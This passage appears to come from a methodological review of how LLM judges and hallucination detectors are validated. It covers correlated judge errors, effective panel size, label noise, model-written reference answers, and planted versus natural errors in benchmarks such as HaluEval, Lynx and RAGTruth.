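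In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the judge answers 800 correctly and a weaker model answers 500 correctly. Both are right on 440, only the weaker model is right on 60, and both are wrong on 140. If the weaker model is graded against the judge's answers, it loses credit for the 60 questions that only it got right and gains credit wherever both gave the same wrong answer.

| Share of the 140 on which the wrong answers match | Weaker model's score (true accuracy 50%) |
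|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 48.7% |
| 60% (the Helm average) | 52.4% |
| 97% (two closely related Llama models on Helm) | 57.6% |

For a model stronger than the judge, the loss is larger and fewer shared wrong answers offset it. Few models ranked this way will seem much better than the judge.

Different kinds of tools can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with three LLM judges on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A tester who validated Jev against labels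 from one of those LLM judges would therefore count most of those errors as correct.

### Why a panel of judges is smaller than it looks

A common remedy is to take labels from a majority vote of several models, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. How far they can cancel depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. If each of *k* judges has an error variance *v*, and every pair of judges has an error correlation *r*, then the variance of their average error is

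(*v* / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *n* independent judges it would be *v* / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy, known as the effective size:

n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

As *k* grows, n_eff approaches a limit of 1 / *r*. At a correlation of 0.4, any number of judges is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

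In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority label. The mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.18 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

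The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority should have been right on about 94%. Agreement was also weak evidence that an answer was correct, since all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much, because each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

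When such a panel supplies the ground truth for a detector that is itself a language model, the detector is graded against the vote of the nine judges, and the mistakes it shares with them raise its score.

A panel with a low effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data, used 21 judge configurations with a mean correlation of 0.36, which gives an effective size of about 2.6. The panel still beat every individual judge. Model family did matter in this study: the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding another prompt for the same model helped less than adding another model.

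A larger effective size also does not guarantee better labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its mean error correlation was 0.21 and its effective size about 3.5. A panel of three newer and much more accurate models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and an effective size of only 1.41. Yet on the 400 pairs that both panels judged, the three-model panel's majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten-judge panel. The formula for effective size describes how much noise averaging removes, and the three models had little noise to remove because they were rarely wrong.

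The effective size matters more for statistical tests, because ten correlated votes on one pair carry less information than ten independent votes. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the judges significantly favoured one group of responses over the other. The difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated every vote as separate, and in 52% when it counted each pair once.

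### When the label is the mistake

Both studies count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label. If a label is wrong, they record an error on that case for every judge that got it right. Wrong labels can therefore make judges' errors look correlated when their real errors are independent.

When judges are accurate, a few wrong labels can make their errors look strongly correlated. If three judges compare pairs of responses, each independently choosing the wrong one in 3.4% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong, each judge will appear to be right 92% of the time and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.56. Hossain and colleagues report these same figures for their three newest models. The correlation alone therefore cannot establish that the models share mistakes, although the match does not prove that 5% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from RewardBench v2, apparently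 the same set that Kohli had avoided because models supplied the labels in several of its categories.

Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise on their ten-judge panel by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels at random. The correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were right just 63% of the time, so a flipped label often turned a real error into an apparent success, and flipping could not add much shared error. The same test on the three accurate models would have been more informative. Flipping labels also adds new errors without measuring how many the labels already contained.

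Kohli's result is harder to explain by wrong labels. The judges disagreed with the majority label on about a third of items. At that error rate, roughly a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the correlation of 0.391 on their own, if the task is simplified to two possible answers. That many wrong labels is possible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and acknowledges that the majority label on those items may reflect a preference more than a correct answer. At least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But on these clearer items, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. Disputed labels may therefore explain part of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

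Judges can also differ from the labels in the same way because they follow a different convention. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set that used graded ratings, and they mostly rated lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that label noise or a common offset could explain the agreement. In their set of learner essays, 46.8% of the labels were averages that fell exactly halfway between two levels and were rounded up. A judge that chose the lower level was counted as wrong, even though that level was equally close to the average.

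To separate these explanations, people need to re-examine individual cases without seeing any of the verdicts. They need to include both the cases where every judge contradicts the label and a random sample of those where every judge agrees with it. The first group contains the label errors that make judges look worse than they are. Correcting only those errors would bias the test in the judges' favour, because errors that the labels and the judges share would remain. It would also be a form of incorporation bias, because the judges' verdicts would determine which labels are re-examined.

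## Whether a model may write its own reference answers

Good reference answers take a long time to write. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full worked answers, and each one took about an hour to create, clean and verify. A language model can draft that many in minutes, which makes it an appealing substitute. Sometimes the model that writes the answers is also the one that will grade with them, or the one being tested. Self-generated reference data means tasks, reference answers or labels that come from the instrument's own model, the model under test, or a model closely related to either.

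### The circularity argument

The standard objection is that such a test is circular:

1. A validation must be able to reveal the instrument's errors.
2. Reference answers and labels from the instrument's own model tend to repeat those errors.
3. So agreement with them is weak evidence that the instrument is accurate.

Suppose the invented institute wants an LLM judge to check figures in its summaries, and has the judge's own model write the reference answers. One source says that free meals raised attendance by three percentage points, but the model mistakenly writes "3%" as the reference. The judge then passes every summary that makes the same mistake and fails those that give the correct figure. If the institute derives its labels from the same references, it won't detect the judge's errors during validation.

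A validation meant to measure how accurate a judge is has to be able to reveal the judge's errors. A comparison that would come out the same for a good judge and a bad one doesn't help tell them apart. But someone who only wants to know whether a new version of the judge behaves differently from the old one doesn't need correct answers.

Whether the references repeat the judge's errors is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues found that related models often give the same wrong answers, which supports the premise that they do, but this is a tendency and there are ways to avoid it. If the model writes its references with a search engine or the source document open, while the judge works from memory, the references could be right where the judge is wrong.

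A more general reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding a number *x* for which *x*³ − 2*x* = 21 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 3 is a solution, since 27 − 6 = 21. A model that could not solve the equation might still reject a wrong solution, including its own. Likewise, looking up whether a cited paper exists is easier than recalling a suitable one. Both checks, though, rely on something other than the model's memory of the answer. If a model is wrong about what an accounting standard requires, it will check an answer against the same wrong rule. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues tested judges on factual and logical correctness, for which crowd preferences are a poor guide, and Krumdick and colleagues summarise the judges' performance on those tests as poor.

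Agreement between a judge and its references is weak evidence that the judge is right, and how weak depends on how many errors the two share. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%. A verdict that agrees with the reference is then right 64 times out of 68, or 94%. With a correlation of 0.4 between the errors, that falls to 87%. If all the errors are shared, the judge and the references always agree, so agreement leaves the chance that a verdict is right at 80%.

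*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) raises a different worry, that human annotations may no longer be reliable ground truth. That may be true for some tasks, but it doesn't justify using circular labels instead. A model's references are a good substitute only if they are more accurate than human ones or contain different errors from the judge's, and someone would have to show that.

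### Judges with and without a correct answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge gains from its own reference answers and from human-written ones. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots, to their own 160 finance questions. MT-Bench supplies reference answers to those 40 questions, written by GPT-4, and its grading procedure uses them by default. On review, 15 of these answers (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning, and the team rewrote them by hand.

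Six models then answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The professionals who had written the finance questions also annotated the responses to them. For 54% of the responses, all three annotators gave the same verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The team dropped the 14% with no consensus or a consensus of "not sure", which left 1,036.

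Five of the six models also served as judges. (The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, did not produce verdicts in the required format reliably enough.) Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the human-written answer. In one task it marked single responses, and in the other it saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. The ground truth was the annotators' labels throughout, and only the reference in the judge's prompt changed. These are the kappas for GPT-4o in the version of March 2025:

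| Task and questions | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Single responses, questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pairs, all questions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

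The second row is the most relevant to the circularity argument. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as a reference barely improved its marking, while using the human answer more than tripled its kappa. The kappa of 0.21 without a reference also roughly measures how much easier checking was than answering. Because it is above zero, GPT-4o could sometimes tell good responses from bad ones on questions it could not answer, but not often enough to be much use as a judge.

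(Kappas in different rows are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends on how common correct responses are, and they are presumably rarer on hard questions. Within a row the responses are the same, so this can't explain the jump from 0.24 to 0.67.)

Judges' own answers are still popular as references, and the results for pairs show why. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) argues for having a judge answer the question first and then grade against that answer, and on pairs this raised GPT-4o's overall kappa from 0.47 to 0.64. The gain came entirely from questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. On the others, it graded worse with its own answer than with no reference. All five judges showed the same pattern on pairs, although the loss for a single judge is small relative to the margin of error. A tester could use a judge's own answers only for the questions it gets right, but someone would first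 have to check those answers.

Judges also passed incorrect responses more often when the responses were their own, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. A model whose answers serve as the reference in a comparison of several models is therefore likely to get more credit than it deserves.

None of this means that a person has to write every reference. For the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the team also gave judges GPT-4o's answers as references, now that people had confirmed they were right:

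| Reference, on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, and a subtly wrong reference did far more harm than an irrelevant one, so the reference's correctness matters most. But confirmed answers exist only for questions the model can answer. GPT-4o got 68.1% of the finance questions right, which left no correct draft to confirm for almost a third of them. Somebody would have had to write those references. Dropping the questions instead would remove the ones on which the judge most needs help.

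### How far the result can be trusted

The annotators could see the human-written answers while they marked the responses, and in one condition the judge could too. If one of those answers was wrong, the annotators and the judge could both follow it, and the study would count their shared mistake as agreement. The same mistake could lower the figures for the other two conditions. Suppose an expert misapplied an accounting standard and GPT-4o applied it correctly. The annotators would mark GPT-4o's answer wrong, and the study would include the question among those GPT-4o "answered wrongly". If GPT-4o, judging without a reference, then marked another model's correct response as correct, the study would count a disagreement.

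Annotators had marked the confirmed GPT-4o answers but had not used them as an answer sheet. These answers still raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.61, about two-thirds of the gain from the human-written answers, so sharing an answer sheet probably does not account for most of the improvement. This check covers only the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Checking the rest, where the human answers made the biggest difference, would require a second group of annotators to mark a sample of responses using textbooks and the standards themselves, without the answer sheet.

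The six models are also old, all dating from 2024, and the revised version of April 2026 keeps them. Some figures changed slightly in the revision. For example, the kappa for GPT-4o on pairs with its own answer now falls from 0.86 on questions it got right to 0.16 on those it got wrong. A current model would presumably answer many more of these questions correctly, which would make its own references less harmful on this set, but that would not help with the questions it still got wrong. The annotators' labels for *No Free Labels* are public, with one row per annotation, so anyone can rerun the comparison with a newer judge.

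Later studies test parts of the result. With the correct answer in its prompt, the LLM judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of factual question. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, removed parts of its judge's instructions one at a time and found that a high-quality reference contributed most to agreement with people. But a newer model is not always a good judge. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the passages that a student-advice chatbot had retrieved and had it score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Its kappa with human raters was 0.400 on whether the passages supported the answers but only 0.144 on whether the answers were correct, and it scored correctness more generously than people did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test of a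 Polish legal exam, where the examiners expected over 90, and an LLM's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. These results fit the earlier findings, but none of the figures is broken down by whether the judge could answer the question.

A human reference also helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and checked whether 13 judges still graded by the reference, as instructed. On science questions, GPT-4o did so 98.5% of the time with the original references, but only 49.8% of the time when the false ones were random answers from other questions. With plausible false answers, the drop was smaller, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-4o often rejected responses that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5's rate fell much less, from 97.6% to 95.3% with random answers and from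 99.4% to 98.1% with plausible ones.

A judge can overrule a bad reference, but when Lee and colleagues took false references from the judge's own wrong answers, the drop in grading reliability nearly vanished. The judges reliably applied references containing the errors they were least able to notice. A tester who relies on a judge to catch faulty references will therefore miss almost all of the judge's own mistakes, though they will catch some made by others. If newer judges follow their references more closely, as GPT-5 did, a wrong reference from any source will do more damage.

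### The defence that rankings survive

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of model-written references in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. ERI contains 57,750 engineering questions with answers, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated the quality of a random tenth. Seven models then answered more than 5,000 questions, and three LLM judges scored their answers from 1 to 5 against the references. GPT-5 had the highest average, 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

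Naser and colleagues address the circularity objection themselves and give four replies. The most important is that ERI measures relative performance rather than absolute correctness. They argue that errors in the references affect all models equally and so do not distort the ranking.

Consider a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each with one right answer, where 10 of the references are wrong:

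| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 90 correct references | 80 | 84 |
| Matches with the 10 wrong references | 8 | 0 |
| **Score** | **88** | **84** |
| True answers where the reference is wrong | at most 2 | 10 |
| **True answers in total** | **at most 82** | **94** |

Model A scores four points higher than Model B, although B gives at least 12 more true answers. Because of the wrong references, eight of A's false answers are marked correct and ten of B's true answers are marked incorrect. One would expect this if A were related to the model that wrote the references and B were not.

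The reply does hold for some errors. If no model ever reproduces a wrong reference, and each model is as accurate on those 10 questions as on the other 90, then every model loses a tenth of its score and the ranking stays the same. Whatever the errors, each wrong reference can shift the gap between two models by at most two points, which happens when one model's false answer is marked correct and the other's true answer is marked wrong. With 10 wrong references, a lead of more than 20 points is therefore real, but any smaller lead could be reversed.

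The same reasoning applies to ERI's averages. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points, and wrong references could produce that whole lead by raising GPT-5's score relative to Claude's by two points on 8.5% of the questions. There is no evidence that this happened, but it needs to be ruled out because GPT-5 is closely related to the model that wrote the references. Producing the 1.52-point gap between GPT-5 and the lowest-ranked model, Llama 3.1 8B, would take the same shift on 76% of the questions, which is hard to believe. So ERI is decent evidence that the strongest models beat the weakest ones at these tasks, but poor evidence of how the top models rank.

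Another reply is that the model that wrote the references, the models under test and the judges share no training pipeline. That is hard to accept when OpenAI made the model that wrote the references, the model that checked their quality, one of the three judges (GPT-4.1 Mini) and the winner. The other two judges come from Anthropic and Mistral, which reduces any one company's influence on the grading but doesn't correct a reference that was already wrong.

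The remaining two replies use the models' scores as evidence about the quality of the references. On 68.8% of the questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4.0. Naser and colleagues conclude that those references are sound, because at least one of the three models would have disagreed with a wrong reference and scored lower. They also count the questions on which these models scored 3.0 or lower, since correct answers could score poorly against a false reference. These made up 1.7% of the questions, and the paper presents this figure as a bound on the risk of hallucinated references.

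Both inferences assume that strong models do not make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the references. If all three share its error, they score well against a wrong reference and the question looks sound. A judge can also hide a wrong reference by ignoring it and giving high marks to a correct answer that contradicts it. The 1.7% includes only visible clashes, so it is not an upper limit on wrong references, and some of those clashes may be hard questions with good references. Setting an upper limit would require human checks or other independent evidence. Naser and colleagues plan a human-verified subset for the next version.

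### Ground truth that is part human and part model

Many testers can afford human labels for only some cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a benchmark built under this constraint. The task was to score the quality of 54 directories of computer code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 directories and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi argues throughout the paper that an LLM judge should not have the final word, and acknowledges that this arrangement gives a model that role. Wahi's reason for using it is that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

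After the most successful change to its prompt, the judge under study matched the labels exactly on 51.9% of the 54 directories, up from 42.6%. In one passage the paper describes this as better agreement with "human experts", though most of the labels came from a model. The gain is five directories, and the published totals don't show how many of those had human labels. Every agent and judge in the study came from one model family. If the labelling model did too, some of the improvement may be closer agreement with a related model.

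Another of the paper's findings has a similar problem. The same prompt had reached 80% agreement on a tuning subset of 15 directories, and Wahi attributes the drop to 51.9% to overfitting, meaning that the prompt suited those 15 cases too closely. The subset appears to be the 15 directories that the engineers scored. If so, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human labels and 16 of the 39 model labels, or 41%. Overfitting could produce that gap, but so could model labels that differ from what the engineers would have given. Nobody can tell which without human scores for some of the other 39 directories.

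The labelling model's average error of 0.3 isn't enough to show that it can write reference answers, because Wahi tuned the model on the same scores used to measure that error. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. Whatever test a study uses, it should report results separately for cases with human labels and cases with model labels, because a combined average would hide any difference between them. If the results are close, readers have some reason to trust the larger set.

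### Where model-written references are still useful

A model can draft reference answers for people to check. The confirmed GPT-4o answers in *No Free Labels* worked nearly as well as human-written ones, and correcting a draft will often take less than an hour. But the checker may accept a draft without properly checking it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The institute's checker should therefore find the attendance figure in the source and write it down before opening the model's draft. She should also count her corrections. If she makes none in several hundred drafts, the drafts may be excellent, but she is at least as likely to have stopped reading them closely.

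Model-written references also work for regression tests, which look for changes between versions of a system. Naser and colleagues recommend ERI for this purpose too. The tester freezes the references and runs the old and new versions on the same questions. The tester then examines every case where the result differs, because a wrong reference can expose a change but can't show whether it was an improvement. For example, if the reference is wrongly "3%", a new version that correctly answers "three percentage points" will lose a mark.

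Finally, a tester can compare a model's answers with one another, for instance by asking the same question in different words. If the question has only one right answer and the replies conflict, the tester knows without a reference that at least one is wrong. Consistent replies prove much less. The two sources in the earlier example were each right 80% of the time, with errors that correlated at 0.4, and they disagreed on 19% of cases. If two replies from one judge behaved like this, following up every disagreement would uncover just under half of the errors in its first replies. It would miss the rest, because both replies would be wrong in the same way.

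## Errors planted on purpose

Natural errors, the ones a model makes in ordinary use, take a lot of reading to find. If one summary in ten contains an invented citation, as in the institute's example, a tester has to check about 1,000 summaries to collect 100 faulty ones. At one in a hundred, she has to check about 10,000. Planting an error takes much less work. The tester takes a sound summary, adds a reference to a paper that does not exist, and knows which line is wrong without searching. She can also choose the kind of error, so she can test for errors that are too rare to collect.

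The label for a planted error doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so it avoids the circularity of self-generated answers. But the label is only as accurate as the maker's knowledge of the error, which depends on how she planted it.

### How testers plant errors

Hand edits give the most control. A person writes the false reference and searches for it to confirm that no such paper exists, which takes minutes per item. A program can make thousands of edits by applying a rule, such as swapping names or changing numbers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used four such rules in *PARALLAX* to corrupt answers for training one of their detectors. But edits made by rule tend to look alike, and a detector may learn the rule instead of the error, like the program that found every invented citation by searching for "John Doe".

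Other testers ask a model to make the mistake. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 faulty answers, dialogue replies and summaries. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and is at most about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote one answer under each of two styles of prompt, then picked the more plausible one.

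*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to make subtle changes to correct answers from existing datasets, so that each answer still looked valid but conflicted with its source text. In one example, the source describes an American football game in which one team's longest field goal was 42 yards and the other's was 41, and the altered answer names the wrong team.

A tester can also plant the falsehood in the question instead of the output. The institute might ask its model to summarise a 2019 study by two researchers who do not exist. Any finding that the model reports from this study is a fabrication. But the model may instead reply that it cannot find the study, or describe a real one on the same topic, so a person has to read and label each response. This is easier than ordinary fact-checking, because the labeller already knows that the study does not exist and doesn't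 have to look anything up. The labeller does need a rule for mixed responses, such as a summary that follows a warning that the study may not exist. The tester also has to search for the invented names beforehand, in case they belong to real researchers.

Nobody asks the model to err in this design, so the fabrications are closer to natural errors than HaluEval's are. They still come from a question that few users would ask. (Testers of AI agents set similar traps, such as tasks that no agent can honestly complete.)

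### When the maker is wrong about the label

A model told to write a false answer may write a true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their samples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions, and that the samples still need quality control. Ravi and colleagues had experts check 50 items from each of four datasets. The experts agreed with the labels on 90% to 96% of the items in each dataset and disagreed on 13 of the 200 overall. The published figures do not show how many of those disagreements came from planted errors that failed and how many from original answers that were already wrong.

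One of their own tables, captioned as examples of hallucinations, includes a question about what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19. The answer given is "rRT-PCR test", which is exactly what the accompanying passage says. Either the attempt to plant an error failed, or a correct answer ended up under the wrong caption.

A planted error can also count as an error under one criterion but not another. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to spot the planted errors in summaries, it missed 3,868 of them. They describe 3,106 of these as factually correct but in conflict with the document. A tester measuring faithfulness to the document would count all 3,868 as misses, while one measuring factual correctness would have to accept that ChatGPT was right to pass most of them.

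Errors already present in the outputs that the tester did not touch can mislead her too. Suppose the institute plants an invented citation in 400 summaries and leaves another 400 alone, counting them as clean. If 40 of those already contain an invented citation, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 36 of them, along with 18 of the 360 that really are clean. The tester records 54 false alarms and reports a specificity of 86.5%, although two-thirds of the 54 were natural errors that the detector correctly caught. To prevent this, somebody has to check the unaltered summaries by hand, which brings back some of the work that planting saved.

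### Detectors on planted and natural errors

Even with correct labels, planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones if they are easier or harder to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on both kinds. They took planted errors from the question-answering part of HaluEval, and natural errors from their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, and from RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers in which people marked the errors. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from given passages. People labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as faulty if any sentence is unfaithful to the passage.

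Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number (their harmonic mean):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The institute's detector has 90 hits, 10 misses and 45 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 180 / 235, or 0.77. Like precision, F1 falls as errors become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The most striking result came from a small open model, Mistral-7B, which Chen and colleagues trained as a detector on each benchmark in turn. It reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval's planted errors but only 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. (A figure caption in the paper gives the range for natural errors as 66–69%.)

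Some of that gap arises because the benchmarks contain different shares of faulty answers. Half of the HaluEval answers are faulty, compared with about 35% in TRIVIA+ and about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers. The RAGTruth share is inferred from the detectors' published precision, sensitivity and accuracy, which can also be used to calculate what F1 would be if half the answers in every benchmark were faulty. The table includes an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted but not trained on the benchmarks.

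| Detector | Benchmark | F1 | F1 if half the answers were faulty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | HaluEval (planted) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned model | RAGTruth (natural) | 0.671 | 0.78 | 0.871 |
| Fine-tuned model | TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.663 | 0.75 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge | HaluEval (planted) | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| LLM judge | RAGTruth (natural) | 0.617 | 0.83 | 0.825 |
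| LLM judge | TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.694 | 0.78 | 0.766 |

The judge's F1 drops from HaluEval to RAGTruth entirely because the two benchmarks have different shares of faulty answers. The judge distinguished faulty answers from clean ones about equally well on both. For the fine-tuned model, equalising the share removes only about a third of the drop in F1 from HaluEval to RAGTruth and about a quarter of the drop from HaluEval to TRIVIA+.

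The benchmarks also differ in the length of their source passages, with a median of 321 characters in HaluEval and about 2,800 in TRIVIA+. Long passages make detection harder. The fine-tuned model's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.725 for passages under 1,000 characters and 0.504 for those over 5,000. But length does not explain the whole gap, because 0.725 is still far below 0.996. TRIVIA+ relies on human labels, and its annotators often disagreed. Even a perfect detector would be marked wrong wherever the final label is wrong. HaluEval also has many more training examples. However, Chen and colleagues picked the fine-tuned model's cut-off to maximise F1 on the test data, which if anything inflates its scores on natural errors.

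The fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.18 higher than the judge's on HaluEval, but only 0.05 higher on RAGTruth and 0.01 higher on TRIVIA+. Something in HaluEval is easy to learn from examples and hard to notice without them. A likely candidate is ChatGPT's phrasing. ChatGPT wrote all of HaluEval's faulty answers, while the clean ones come from an existing question-answering dataset, so a detector can score well by recognising the phrasing without checking any facts. That shortcut does not exist in RAGTruth or TRIVIA+, where models wrote the clean answers too. Nobody has shown that the fine-tuned model used it. A simple test would be to have ChatGPT reword the clean answers, check that their meaning hasn't changed, and measure how far the model's score falls.

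### Training on planted errors

A second piece of evidence comes from Lynx, a detector that Ravi and colleagues trained largely on planted errors. They started from Llama-3-70B and trained it on 2,400 examples from four datasets, with an altered answer in half of the examples. They then tested it on HaluBench, a benchmark they assembled from six sources. When Lynx did worse than the original Llama-3-70B on RAGTruth, they trained another version with 2,000 more samples from RAGTruth. The table gives the accuracy of all three models.

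| Part of HaluBench | Errors | Llama-3-70B | Lynx | With more RAGTruth data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Planted | 87.0% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| FinanceBench | Planted | 72.7% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| DROP | Planted | 69.4% | 86.4% | 85.3% |
| COVID-QA | Planted | 85.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| PubMedQA | Planted | 82.6% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 83.8% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

Training Lynx improved its accuracy on every part with planted errors but reduced it on RAGTruth, the only part with natural ones. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain an error, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 82.2%, two percentage points more than Lynx. RAGTruth was also one of the four datasets that supplied the training examples, so unfamiliar source texts are not an obvious explanation for the drop.

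The drop of 3.6 points amounts to about 32 answers and could partly be chance. The recovery in the last column also doesn't prove that the detector needed natural errors in particular, since more examples from any dataset tend to help on that dataset. Still, like the result from Chen and colleagues, this one suggests that training on planted errors can make a detector better at finding them without helping it find natural errors.

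### A stronger claim about benchmark artefacts

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations comes from flaws in how popular benchmarks were built. They tested 22 detection methods, most of which read a model's internal states or its word probabilities, on six datasets. They divide these into four in which the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, and two in which a model answered freely. In their two best-known results, a simple text-similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, and all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. If both results held, planted errors would be recognisable from surface wording, and natural errors would be nearly undetectable by these methods.

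The first result runs into trouble at the definition of the score. It compares two texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare ones:

score = similarity(hallucinated answer, reference answer)

AUROC needs a separate score for each answer, but this formula gives one score for each pair. For example, if the similarity between the hallucinated answer "U.S. Highway 70" and the reference "U.S. Highway 60" is 0.6, giving both answers that score does not distinguish them. If every pair is scored this way, the faulty and clean answers have identical sets of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

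The 0.98 must therefore come from some other rule, which the paper does not state. Perhaps the score compares each answer with the reference, so that a clean answer identical to the reference gets a perfect 1 and nearly every faulty answer gets less. That would produce an AUROC close to 1 on HaluEval, but a detector in ordinary use has no reference to compare with. But the same rule would presumably also produce values close to 1 on the other datasets with paired answers, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu report only 0.69 and 0.71. Whatever the rule was, the 0.98 does not show that planted answers can be recognised from their wording alone. The results of Chen and colleagues are better evidence for that suspicion.

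Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that HaluEval puts the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. In Li and colleagues' main test, the model sees only one of the two, chosen at random. They added the correct answer only in a side experiment, where ChatGPT's accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. Both answers may therefore appear together because of how a later study formatted the data, and earlier results on HaluEval are not necessarily affected.

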